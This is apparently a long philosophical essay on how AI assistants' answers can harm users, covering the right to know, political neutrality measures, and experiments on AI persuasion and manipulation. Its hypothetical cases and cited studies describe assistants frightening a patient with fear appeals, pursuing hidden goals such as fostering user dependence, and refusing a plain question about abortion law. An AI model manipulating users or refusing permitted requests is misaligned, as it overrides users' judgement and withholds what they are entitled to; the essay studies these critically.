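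Dependence might also create duties. Mollema discusses what the philosopher Keith Harris calls epistemic domination, one party's capacity to control what evidence another has. Parents have this power over young children and usually use it for the children's good. An AI developer has some of it over a user who consults only its system, and much less over one who compares several sources.

Some rights to know may not depend on law or government. *The Case for Epistemic Reparations* argues that victims of grave injustices, along with their families and communities, have such a right to the truth about what happened. The duty to tell them surely falls first on the state or army responsible. A developer has the smaller duty not to make things worse, for example by letting its assistant tell a bereaved family that a well-documented airstrike never happened.

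### Which information is owed?

People of all political persuasions agree that shoppers should be able to find out whether a cake contains peanuts, and borrowers what interest they are paying. They agree because the purpose of the information is obvious. Agreement is harder to reach on public affairs. Watson says that news coverage must not mislead or dwell on trivial matters, but she acknowledges that people disagree about how to decide what is misleading or trivial.

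She tests an omission by asking whether it seriously impedes people's ability to form justified true beliefs about a claim. The test works well when there is a definite claim to check. Before the referendum, newspapers warned that Turkey would soon join the EU, often without mentioning that Britain could veto its membership. Readers needed that fact to judge how likely Turkey was to join, whichever way they planned to vote. The test gives less guidance about what voters should know overall, because someone who cares most about national sovereignty and someone who cares most about trade will disagree about which facts an honest newspaper must include.

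In *Santa, socials, and secrets*, Brown and Chan (2025) apply Watson's framework to social media and argue that it is similarly loose, since it is compatible with contrasting policies on moderation and transparency. Two AI developers could likewise both claim to respect the right to know, even if one's assistant answers every question about the law and the other's sends users to official sources.

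People may disagree about what knowledge is. The philosopher Mathias Risse has proposed epistemic rights as a new generation of human rights. *Epistemic Rights as Human Rights* questions whether his account is universal and contrasts it with a Confucian view of knowledge as embodied and tied to context and virtue. A right to receive true statements might leave out much of what a Confucian thinks people are entitled to learn.

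### The five sample answers

In *the wrong date*, the user had a claim to an accurate answer once the assistant answered her question. Watson allows that a newspaper may infringe a reader's right without violating it when its journalists could not reasonably have spotted an error. If the developer took reasonable care, it has the same excuse, and the user has little to complain about.

*The one-sided safety summary* resembles the unpublished Puerto Rican study. The user asked about safety and was not told what she was entitled to know. The supplement's manufacturer would have the clearest duty to give her that information, but the developer also owes her an answer that is not misleadingly incomplete. She has this right even if the supplement turns out to be safe.

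In *the frightened patient*, the woman may have received all the information she was owed. She could still object that the assistant used her fear to sway her instead of treating her as someone capable of weighing reasons. This is close to Fricker's idea of being treated as an object. Her complaint would be stronger if she had explained why she was hesitating and the assistant had dismissed her explanation because of her accent or age.

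The user in *the refused question* has a strong claim to know the law she lives under, but mainly against the state that made it. The developer has a weaker duty, which the assistant might satisfy by telling her where to look. If the assistant answers the same question for people who write in standard English but refuses those who write in a dialect, she also has a complaint about unequal access.

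In *The two minimum-wage answers*, both users wanted evidence about a policy they may have to vote on, and each received only part of it. If the duty of newspapers extends to assistants, the developer has failed both users. It is harder to call this access injustice, because neither user clearly received less than the other.

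## Harm as unfair treatment of opposing viewpoints

On the fifth view, an answer is bad if it favours one side of a value question on which reasonable people disagree. The assistant would then be unfair in the same way as a debate moderator who gives one candidate ten minutes and the other only two. Even if the moderator says nothing false, frightens nobody and answers everything the audience asks, the second candidate has reason to complain, and so do voters who wanted to hear both candidates before deciding.

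This view applies only to value questions, since an answer that takes the right side on a factual question is not unfair to anyone. An answer can push an opponent of carbon taxes towards supporting them without giving him any false beliefs. He can still object that it treated his position less fairly, and an undecided user can object that it argued only one side properly.

### Mill and Rawls

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that we should meet opposing opinions "in their most plausible and persuasive form". An unpopular opinion may be true, or partly true, and even people who are right do not fully understand why until they have faced the best case against their view. If Mill is correct, an assistant that gives a weak version of the case against abortion also does a disservice to users who support abortion rights.

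John Rawls observed that people in a free society keep disagreeing about religion, morality and how to live, even when they reason honestly. He called this reasonable pluralism and concluded that the state should not promote one outlook on these questions over another. He also proposed that people choose principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Someone who did not know whether she would favour or oppose abortion would probably not choose an assistant that argued for one side.

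Rawls was writing about states, not private companies. A newspaper can campaign for a party without wronging its readers, at least if they know it does. Stray and colleagues accept that there are good arguments for AI designed for advocacy. They claim only that society needs some assistants that people on all sides use and trust, because opposing groups that rely on separate sources will find it harder to resolve their other disagreements.

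### Why full neutrality is impossible

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no assistant can avoid favouring some political viewpoints. The midpoint between left and right is itself a position, which moderates hold. Saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. Even the wish to be neutral rests on values such as tolerance, which not everyone ranks highly. Training data and human raters also introduce bias, and because a model's output is partly random, a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer.

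Some of these arguments damage the fifth view more than others. The point about moderates counts against splitting the difference, but not against explaining both positions. Defenders of the view can also admit that they value tolerance. The argument about silence is a more serious problem for the view, because refusing to answer seems the safest way to stay out of a dispute.

Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. Four apply to a single answer. The assistant can refuse, which treats both sides alike but could keep members of a minority from learning their rights. It can avoid the question by giving related information. For example, it might report the current share of the budget that goes to schools when asked what the share should be, though some readers would take that as an endorsement.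 It can present every reasonable viewpoint, which makes answers long and requires someone to decide what is reasonable. Or it can take a side and label the answer as biased.

Three more approaches apply to a system's behaviour as a whole. Uniform neutrality means giving every user the same answer and treating comparable subjects alike, for example by sounding no warmer about Obama than about Trump. Reflective neutrality means mirroring each user's politics. An assistant cannot fully do both. The third approach is to publish the system's known biases, perhaps in a format like a nutrition label, although Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that a biased model can influence even users who know about the bias.

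The last approximation applies to the whole market of assistants, in which those with different biases compete, as newspapers do, and users choose among them or compare several. This works only if people know how each one leans and can find alternatives, and Fisher and colleagues say that most current models lean liberal. If so, a new chatbot that argued only for conservative positions would make the market more balanced, even though its own answers would be unfair.

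### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues propose that the best answer to a controversial question is the one that wins as much approval as possible from people on opposing sides while keeping their approval equal. They call this standard maximum equal approval, and researchers can test it by asking people.

The definition uses a Pareto frontier. Suppose an assistant could give any of four answers to a question about raising the minimum wage, and people on each side of the debate rate each answer from 0 to 1.

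| Answer | Approval from supporters of a rise | Approval from opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for the rise | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Argues against the rise | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Makes the case for each side | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Says only that the issue is complicated | 0.52 | 0.52 |

An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. The first three answers are on it. The last answer is the most equal of the four only because it disappoints both sides to the same degree. It is not on the frontier, since both sides prefer the answer that makes each side's case.

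Stray and colleagues then choose the most equal answer on the frontier:

y* = arg min f(s₁(y), s₂(y)), for y in P

Here y is a possible answer, P is the Pareto frontier, s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval scores, and f measures the imbalance between them, for example as the absolute difference |s₁ − s₂|. In the example, the differences on the frontier are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.02, so the rule picks the answer with a difference of 0.02, which presents the case for each side. Other choices of f, such as one that maximises the lower of the two scores, would pick the same answer here and made little difference in the study.

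### What Americans approved of

The study recruited 7,434 people in the United States and covered 20 issues, including abortion, gun control and a $15 federal minimum wage. For each issue, the researchers used ten questions, almost all adapted from real Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly worded on either side. Five models answered each question in their default manner. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 write one answer favoring each side and a balanced one that gave the two sides paragraphs of equal length and ended with the trade-offs. The limit was 150 words.

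Each participant stated a position on four issues, read one answer about each without knowing which model had written it, and rated each answer on seven statements. That produced 208,152 ratings. The table shows average approval from people on the more conservative and more liberal sides of each issue, regardless of party. It also shows how often each type of answer came closest to maximum equal approval.

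| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Best on this share of issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (GPT) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Conservative side only (GPT) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| Liberal side only (GPT) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

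Grok's default answers show why equal approval alone is not enough. Liberals and conservatives approved of them almost equally, but both preferred the balanced answers. Liberals liked GPT's default answers slightly more than the balanced ones, while conservatives liked them much less. Since GPT-5.4 wrote both sets of answers, the gap reflects different instructions, and a developer could probably close much of it without a better model.

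Approval of answers that included both sides was on average less than 10% lower than approval of answers that argued only for the reader's own position. On abortion, however, conservative approval fell 26%, and on moving police funding to social services, liberal approval fell 14%. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to disapproval of including the other side at all.

When participants rated the fairness of answers, balanced answers scored at most 2% lower on average than answers that supported the participant's own side. This small gap is reassuring about balance but not about people's judgement of fairness, because participants rated answers arguing only for their own side at least as fair as balanced ones. Researchers therefore can't determine whether an answer is fair by asking only the people whose side it favours.

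The participants were all American and mostly female, and each read a few short answers in a survey. They might feel differently about a balanced assistant after using it for a year.

### Slant and coverage

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured how strongly people think AI models' responses lean towards one party. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans judge the responses. On 18 of the questions, participants saw nearly all the models' responses as left-leaning.

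Perceptions of slant can mislead, because people with strong opinions tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. But this effect cannot easily explain why many Democrats also saw a left-wing lean. The larger problem is that an answer can have no slant and still be useless. A refusal, for example, favours neither party, and a bland answer may leave out the views of people who agree with neither.

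Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measure coverage instead. The "Overton window" is the range of views that a society treats as reasonable, and their score is the share of those views that an answer represents, averaged over many questions. To find the views, they had 1,208 Americans write their opinions on 60 questions and vote on one another's statements. They then grouped people who voted alike. An answer covers a group's view if the group's members, on average, rate their perspective as at least mostly represented (4 out of 5).

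The study found six views on gun control among its participants. Suppose an answer covered only two of them: the call for stricter laws, which about 61% of participants held, and a mixed position held by about 5%. If each view counts equally, the answer scores 2/6, or 0.33. If each view counts in proportion to its supporters, the same answer scores about 0.66. The answer can therefore seem narrow or fairly representative, depending on whether we count views or people.

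The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Counting a view as covered when any one of the eight models covers it raises the score to only 0.69. Models that people judged less slanted tended to cover fewer views, with a correlation of −0.41, but this comparison used only seven models and the result could easily be chance. OpenAI's o4-mini showed this pattern strongly, ranking as the second most slanted model in the Westwood study and covering the most views on the political questions that the two studies shared.

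Coverage alone is an inadequate measure because an assistant can raise it by listing every opinion it can think of. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes also checking validity, the share of views in an answer that people support or regard as defensible. An answer that lists eight views, including all four that anybody holds, has perfect coverage but a validity of one half.

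*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the scoring often favours an answer that takes one stance. The paper was testing its own models, which present several perspectives, so there was a motive for the criticism, but it is plausible. If six groups each get one sentence and rate their representation at 3.5, the answer counts as covering none of them and scores 0, while an answer that presents only one group's view scores 1/6.

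The length of an answer can affect all these measures. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a Washington Post test in which 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both perspectives 93% of the time. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias* repeated the test and got a similar figure for GPT-5.5 with the newspaper's instructions. But the share fell to 62% without the 30-word limit, and to 34% without any of the newspaper's general instructions. A 30-word limit leaves little room for a second side, though it doesn't explain why the side included was usually the left.

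### The developers' own tests

AI companies also test their models for political bias, partly because the US government has demanded neutral AI from its contractors. OpenAI uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative wording. GPT-5 thinking scores each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. It checks for one-sided coverage, unjustified refusals, and answers that dismiss the user's viewpoint, amplify it, or present political opinions as the tested model's own.

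In OpenAI's October 2025 test of political bias, o3 had the worst score of the four models, 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower (less biased) than their predecessors. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That figure is a poor measure of how ChatGPT handles politics, because most of those responses are about other subjects, as OpenAI partly acknowledges. The test also leaves out web search, so it would not detect a model that wrote neutrally but took its sources from one side.

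Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test built on 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and one for an essay defending the Republican alternative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether a model answers both requests with similar depth, engagement and evidence. Six 2025 models received these scores for even-handedness: Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic warns that differences in how it configured the models may have affected the results.

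A model could be even-handed in this sense while telling everyone what they want to hear. It would score very well if it wrote equally slick propaganda for both parties. Anthropic separately measures whether answers acknowledge opposing views, and Opus 4.1 scored only 46% on this and Sonnet 4.5 only 35%. Low scores are partly excusable, since a user who requests a persuasive essay has not asked for the other side.

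Both companies rely on models to grade models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness in 92% of cases, compared with 85% in a similar exercise with human graders. But agreement between models is weak evidence of accuracy if they share a bias. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often label neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models also recognised far-left content 19.2% of the time but far-right content only 2.0%. Labelling articles is a different task from grading answers, but these results are a good reason to check the graders against people from both the left and the right.

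### Approval is not accuracy

People can approve of a false answer, and maximum equal approval could even favour leaving out an important fact. Suppose an answer about raising the minimum wage omits a well-supported finding on job losses and gets an approval score of 0.68 from both supporters and opponents of the rise. Adding the finding increases opponents' approval to 0.70 and reduces supporters' approval to 0.62. Both versions are on the Pareto frontier, but the formula selects the one without the finding because its scores are equal.

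Stray and colleagues expect the opposite in practice. Each side should object to misleading arguments from the other, so an answer that wins broad approval will tend to be factual. They present this as a hypothesis for future research. The hypothesis seems most likely to hold when readers know the subject well. In the example, opponents of the rise will mark down the shorter answer for its omission only if they have heard of the finding.

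They also reject the idea that a neutral assistant should never change anyone's mind, because such an assistant would have to hide the most persuasive facts. A defender of the fifth view could go further by requiring accuracy first and using approval only to choose among accurate answers. That would address the omission of job losses, if accuracy includes not leaving out important evidence. People would still disagree about some findings because they trust different sources.

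### False balance

An answer creates false balance when it treats a weak position as if it were as credible as a strong one. Fisher and colleagues warn that this can mislead people about how much support a view deserves. For example, an answer would mislead readers if it gave equal space to doctors who think smoking causes cancer and to a few who deny it.

Considering only value questions removes the clearest cases, but many questions mix facts and values. An assistant can handle some of these by separating the two. For example, it could give everyone the same summary of the evidence on carbon emissions, then explain why people who accept that evidence still disagree about a carbon tax.

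Some people think that certain value questions also have only one acceptable answer. One participant in Stray and colleagues' study wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". Only about one rating in 250 included a complaint of this kind. Participants strongly disliked 4% of the balanced answers they read, and they complained of false balance in about a tenth of those cases. But the researchers had chosen issues on which Americans are closely divided. An answer that gave equal space to supporters and opponents of slavery would presumably do much worse, and the fifth view needs to include a reason why it should.

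### Choosing the sides

Stray and colleagues suggest choosing which positions to include by how many people hold them. If the population has n people and an answer has room for k positions, the answer should include a position that represents any group of at least n/k people with sufficiently similar opinions. In a population of 1,000 with room for four positions, a group of 250 would qualify. This limits the assistant's power to decide which ideas are respectable, but it could exclude opinions like Mill's support for votes for women, which few people shared at the time. Mill wanted us to hear unpopular opinions partly because they might be right.

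The number also depends on which population we count. A group that is large in one state may be a tiny share of the country. A question that divides Americans, such as whether government should guarantee healthcare, may be barely controversial in other countries.

Another objection is that equal treatment of unequal groups preserves the advantage of the stronger one. A landlords' association with a large publicity budget may keep its advantage over tenants facing eviction if each side gets one paragraph. Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval already gives a small group as much weight as a large one, and that people often disagree about which side has more power. They also worry that if an assistant openly favours the weaker side, the other side will stop using it. That is a good practical reason for equal treatment, but it doesn't show that the tenants have no valid complaint. Stray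 and colleagues also accept that unequal weights may sometimes be better, and that some positions, such as incitement to imminent violence, should be excluded.

### The five sample answers

Giving the wrong year for a battle is not unfair to opposing viewpoints, because reasonable people do not disagree about the year based on their values.

*The one-sided safety summary* is one-sided about evidence, so the fifth view adds little to the complaint that it was misleading. Giving the reassuring and worrying studies equal space might even make the summary worse, if one group is much better than the other. The view would apply if the user had asked whether a small risk was worth taking.

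In *the frightened patient*, the assistant favoured one answer to a personal decision that may involve values as well as medical facts. If the patient hesitated for religious reasons, the assistant did not consider them. But unfairness to opposing viewpoints does not explain the most troubling part of the conversation, which was that the assistant used fear to influence her. An assistant that frightened some patients into accepting vaccines and others into declining them would be more even-handed, but no kinder.

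The refusal in *The refused question* could be unfair even though the assistant took no position on abortion. If the assistant won't explain abortion law to anyone but readily explains how gun law differs between states, people who care about abortion have grounds to complain. Even a consistent refusal may favour one side if it mostly affects women who need to know where they can get an abortion.

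Each of the two minimum-wage answers is unfair to the side whose studies it omits. A defender of uniform neutrality would also object that the answer changed with the user's politics, but a defender of reflective neutrality might call the system fair because it favoured each user's own side. Anthropic's paired test could score the two answers as highly even-handed if they were equally detailed and well supported. Maximum equal approval would expose the problem more reliably, because it requires people on both sides to judge the same answer.

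## Does it matter how a belief was changed if the belief is true?

Someone who holds the welfare view or the accuracy view can approve of how the assistant persuaded the frightened patient, since the vaccine benefits her and she does not have to believe anything false, but someone who holds the manipulation view cannot, because the assistant exploited her fear.

People can disagree in this way even when they agree on the facts of the case, but they often defend their verdicts with assumptions about how persuasion works. Those who excuse the assistant tend to assume that she would have refused the vaccine without the pressure, while those who condemn it often assume that fear overpowers people in a way that argument does not. Researchers have now tested versions of both assumptions on tens of thousands of people.

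### An assistant that never changes anyone's mind

Stray and colleagues argue that if a developer tried to avoid this dispute by building an assistant that had no influence on anyone's opinions, the assistant would have to hide the most persuasive facts. Suppose a man thinks there is a 50% chance that a supplement is safe, but the whole evidence supports 30%. An honest summary would lower his estimate, so an assistant that had to keep it at 50% would leave out some of the worrying studies. In an earlier version of the argument, which appears in Tech and Social Cohesion's *The AI changed my mind. Should it?* (2025), Stray says more bluntly that such a machine "would lie".

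The assistant would also have to work out what each user already believed, because a fact that one person already knows may change another's mind. It would then choose what to tell users based on how the information would affect them, without their knowledge. That is close to hidden influence, so even a defender of the manipulation view has reason to reject this approach.

Influence alone, then, cannot be the harm. Stray and colleagues add that if one side has better arguments, those arguments should persuade people. Most people would accept this, but it doesn't settle the case of the frightened patient, because the assistant didn't persuade her with a better argument.

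### Do manipulative tactics work better?

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether manipulative tactics make a model more persuasive. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, they report nine experiments on the company's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their opinion on a public policy, or on which of two investment funds or two dietary supplements to choose. Some then read one-sided information cards. Others chatted with the model, which had a hidden goal, such as steering them towards one of the supplements. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt. In the rest, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

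Afterwards, participants stated their opinion again and could act on it, for example by giving up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement they preferred.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics when the researchers had asked for them, compared with 8.8% when they had not. Yet asking for manipulation made no significant difference to how often people changed their opinions or actions. On investments, the manipulative instructions made people more likely to strengthen a view they already held, but no more likely to reverse it or to stake money on it. On supplements, the instructions did lead more people to reverse their views.

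More surprisingly, participants in policy conversations were *less* likely to come to agree with the model when it had appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to when it had maligned other people. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear mainly with people who were already resisting it. The count of these tactics also depends on another language model's judgement of what is manipulative.

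Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found a similar gap between tactics and effects. They had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, on matters such as loneliness or whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim that served its owner, such as making the user more dependent on it, and in others one that served the user. Scores from four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion did not track how far people's beliefs had moved.

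Results like these weaken the excuse that frightening the patient was necessary. A rescuer who breaks someone's arm has no defence if he could simply have opened the door, and if calm reasons would have persuaded the patient just as well, she was frightened for nothing. The excuse could still hold, because manipulative instructions reversed more beliefs in the supplement experiment, the one closest to her case. But even that experiment differs greatly from her case, since it concerned a fictional supplement rather than the fear of dying alone.

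Even on the manipulation view, evidence that guilt trips usually fail matters if the harm is loss of control. A person who shrugs off a guilt trip has kept control of her decision, like the buyer who sees through the salesman's trick, so the evidence should lower our estimate of how many people guilt trips harm. It needn't improve our opinion of a company whose assistant keeps trying them. Akbulut and colleagues, however, count every manipulative attempt as a process harm, even a failed one.

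A defender of the accuracy view learns less from the DeepMind experiments. The researchers could not ethically cause real harm, and they invented both the supplements and the funds, so participants had no true answer to move towards or away from.

### Persuading people with facts

Much larger experiments suggest that AI models persuade people mainly by giving them information. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, and compared eight strategies. Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, while those told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted it by 8.3. Recasting the argument in terms of the listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction. Tailoring arguments to the individual added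 less than one point.

Lin and colleagues (2025) tested AI persuasion on voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Lin's team found that the models succeeded by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

Many of the "facts" were wrong, which undercuts what should otherwise reassure people who worry about manipulation, since rational persuasion consists of giving reasons and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate overall, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, it became more persuasive, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Selecting the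 reply likely to be most persuasive had a similar but smaller effect on open models, raising persuasion by 2.3 points and lowering accuracy by 2.2.

The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, however. Telling one model to make things up increased its false claims without making it significantly more persuasive. Across the experiments, false claims had no extra effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A likely explanation is that a model pushed to make more factual claims starts to run out of accurate ones.

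On the accuracy view, it is not immediately clear that the most persuasive conversations are harmful. In the set-ups that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, a model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The averages across all set-ups were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. So a listener in one of the most persuasive conversations would hear roughly seven false claims instead of one, but also about fifteen true ones instead of five. Whether she ends up better informed depends on which claims she believes and how much each matters.

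*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether AI models could beat skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The models, among them Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, shifted people's opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. But listeners were almost unable to tell who was telling them falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with the listener's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. People also felt that they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

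That last finding should worry a veritist more than the error rate. If listeners discarded the false claims, an assistant that made many claims and got 70% of them right would still leave them better informed. Since they don't, they depend on the developer to keep the claims accurate. Some models in the study were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, so the problem isn't inherent in AI persuasion.

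### Reasons or sheer volume?

Persuading people with information might still be manipulation if it works by overwhelming them. In the contest with the debaters, the models' replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to roughly human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI and studied its replies. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of its persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims.

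Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations and say they cannot tell from their data which is right. Each additional claim might add a little weight to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener finds convincing. Or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case, without weighing the claims on it. In the first two explanations, listeners respond to the content, as they would to a well-prepared human speaker. The third is a mental shortcut, and a developer who trained a model to exploit it would be getting around people's judgement even if every claim were true.

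Whether much AI persuasion counts as manipulative on the manipulation view therefore depends on an open psychological question. One test would be to pad some answers with true but irrelevant claims. If the padding persuaded people, defenders of the view would have good reason to call long, fast answers manipulative, but if it made no difference, they should be more willing to accept that the models were giving people reasons. Pace matters too, because the researchers suggest that long, rapid messages may have left listeners less chance to think of objections. Giving the frightened patient thirty accurate facts about the vaccine in two minutes would not obviously have respected her judgement much more than frightening her did.

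### The same method in both directions

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot that argued against it with evidence. Their belief weakened and remained weaker two months later. Such a conversation has something to recommend it on each view, because people's beliefs become more accurate, the chatbot changes them with evidence, and someone who stops believing that doctors are plotting against him may take better care of his health.

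The same kind of conversation can also spread conspiracy beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, compared a model that argued against conspiracy theories with one that argued for them, and concluded that people do not inherently resist an AI that misleads them more than one that informs them. But arguing against the theories produced more large changes of mind and improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, whereas arguing for them had little effect on the posts. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

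How a belief was changed matters on the accuracy view because a method that leads to a true belief in one case may lead to false ones in others. Suppose a persuasive assistant can move a listener's credence from 0.5 to 0.8 in whatever it argues for. If the claim is true, her inaccuracy, measured by squared error, falls from 0.25 to 0.04. If it is false, her inaccuracy rises to 0.64. The assistant therefore makes people's beliefs more accurate on average only if it argues for the truth more than 65% of the time. Appeals to fear carry the same risk, since they could turn patients against a vaccine as easily as persuade them to take it.

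A veritist has her own reason to care how a belief was changed. Goldman, himself a veritist, is known for the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produces it. On that theory, the patient's belief is true but poorly supported if the assistant would have frightened her into believing whatever it promoted.

The reason is strongest when nobody yet knows what is true. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) study theories that are still developing. In the first hours after an assassination, for example, an assistant cannot be sure that every rumour is false, and users can judge its answer only by whether it reported the available evidence fairly and showed how uncertain that evidence was.

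Veritists and defenders of the manipulation view would still disagree about an imaginary assistant that is never mistaken and uses fear only to persuade people of what is true. Only the defenders of the manipulation view would object to it, and no evidence of its accuracy would remove their objection.

### From beliefs to actions

On the welfare view, a change of belief matters mostly because of what the person does next. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with AI increased the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but found no evidence that the effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. An assistant that is good at convincing people that a vaccine is safe may not be good at getting them to book an appointment, so we can't infer the benefit from the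 change of belief.

The effects also fade. Five to ten months after the experiment comparing AI with debaters, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a related experiment, Claude persuaded people to give an average of 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than professional fundraisers did. When participants had another bonus to spend about four and a half months later, the researchers could not detect any effect of the first conversation.

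How much the fading matters depends on whether the decision requires a single action or continued effort. A patient whom an assistant frightens into getting vaccinated keeps the benefit even after forgetting the conversation, because the vaccination takes only an afternoon. Someone frightened into a diet will probably give it up within months, and may then remember only the fear.

None of these experiments measured whether persuasion left people better off. To change the mind of a welfare theorist who approves of the assistant's tactics, a study would have to compare patients who were frightened with patients who were given reasons, and follow both groups long enough to see who got the vaccine and who avoided the doctor afterwards. If the frightened patients ended up healthier, the theorist's approval would be justified. If both groups got the vaccine equally often but the frightened patients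 stayed away from hospitals, the tactic would be wrong on the welfare view too.

### Would she approve afterwards?

Perhaps the patient could settle the matter if we told her everything about the vaccine and how the assistant persuaded her, then asked whether she approved. This is appealing because it relies on her judgement rather than the developer's or a philosopher's.

A woman persuaded to get a vaccine may be glad she had it but furious about the conversation that persuaded her. A welfare theorist will focus on her gladness and a defender of the manipulation view on her fury, so her reaction won't settle their disagreement, though it will clarify what they disagree about.

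The influence may also have affected the judgement we are asking her to use. If she is still terrified, her approval may just come from the fear. The problem is worse for someone like the lonely user in Shen and colleagues' study, whose assistant might have the hidden aim of making him depend on it. If it succeeds, he may sincerely say he is grateful. Approval would mean little unless it lasted after the fear had passed or the dependence had ended, and it may be hard to tell when that has happened.

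The closest experimental evidence comes from the 2026 work on promoting conspiracies, in which later corrections reversed the effect on people's beliefs. This suggests people would not keep many of those beliefs once they had better information, which is a good reason to think the participants would not have endorsed them. But a person can give up a belief without objecting to how they acquired it. A belief's disappearance also doesn't show that the person rejected it, since most of the opinions that AI changed in the debating experiments faded without anyone correcting them.

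A failed test is therefore more informative than a passed one. If a user drops a belief as soon as she learns what the assistant left out, a veritist can conclude that the assistant misled her. If she keeps the belief but resents the method, her reaction supports the complaint of manipulation. Her approval proves less, because it may come from good luck, lingering influence or a forgiving temperament. Researchers could collect this evidence with little extra effort. Both the DeepMind experiments and Shen and colleagues' study ended with a debriefing, where researchers could ask people whether they still held their new opinion and whether they minded how they had come to hold it.

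Approval given afterwards is not permission, even if it is sincere and well informed. A friend who secretly takes your savings, invests them and returns twice the amount may earn your thanks, but he still took the money without asking. It would be different if the patient had told the assistant a month earlier that she always puts off vaccinations and that it should frighten her if necessary. On the welfare view, the two conversations would be morally alike, because the fear would be just as unpleasant and the vaccine just as good for her. On the manipulation view, her request would change the case almost completely, because the assistant would be carrying out her own decision.

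## Is withholding information a harm?

Unlike the frightened patient, the user in *the refused question* got no answer. She asked how abortion law differs between American states, the assistant declined to explain, and she gave up. The assistant gave her no false beliefs and did not play on her fears. She may have been harmed, or she may only have missed out on a benefit, like someone who doesn't get a present. The difference matters because most people think we have stronger duties not to harm others than to help them.

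### The omission problem

Accounts that define harm as being left worse off face what philosophers call the omission problem, which is that they can count a mere failure to help as a harm. In Bradley's example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, who would have loved them, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them for himself. Robin would have been better off if Batman had not kept the clubs, so the counterfactual comparative account implies that Batman harmed him. Bradley finds this implausible, because merely failing to benefit someone is not harming him.

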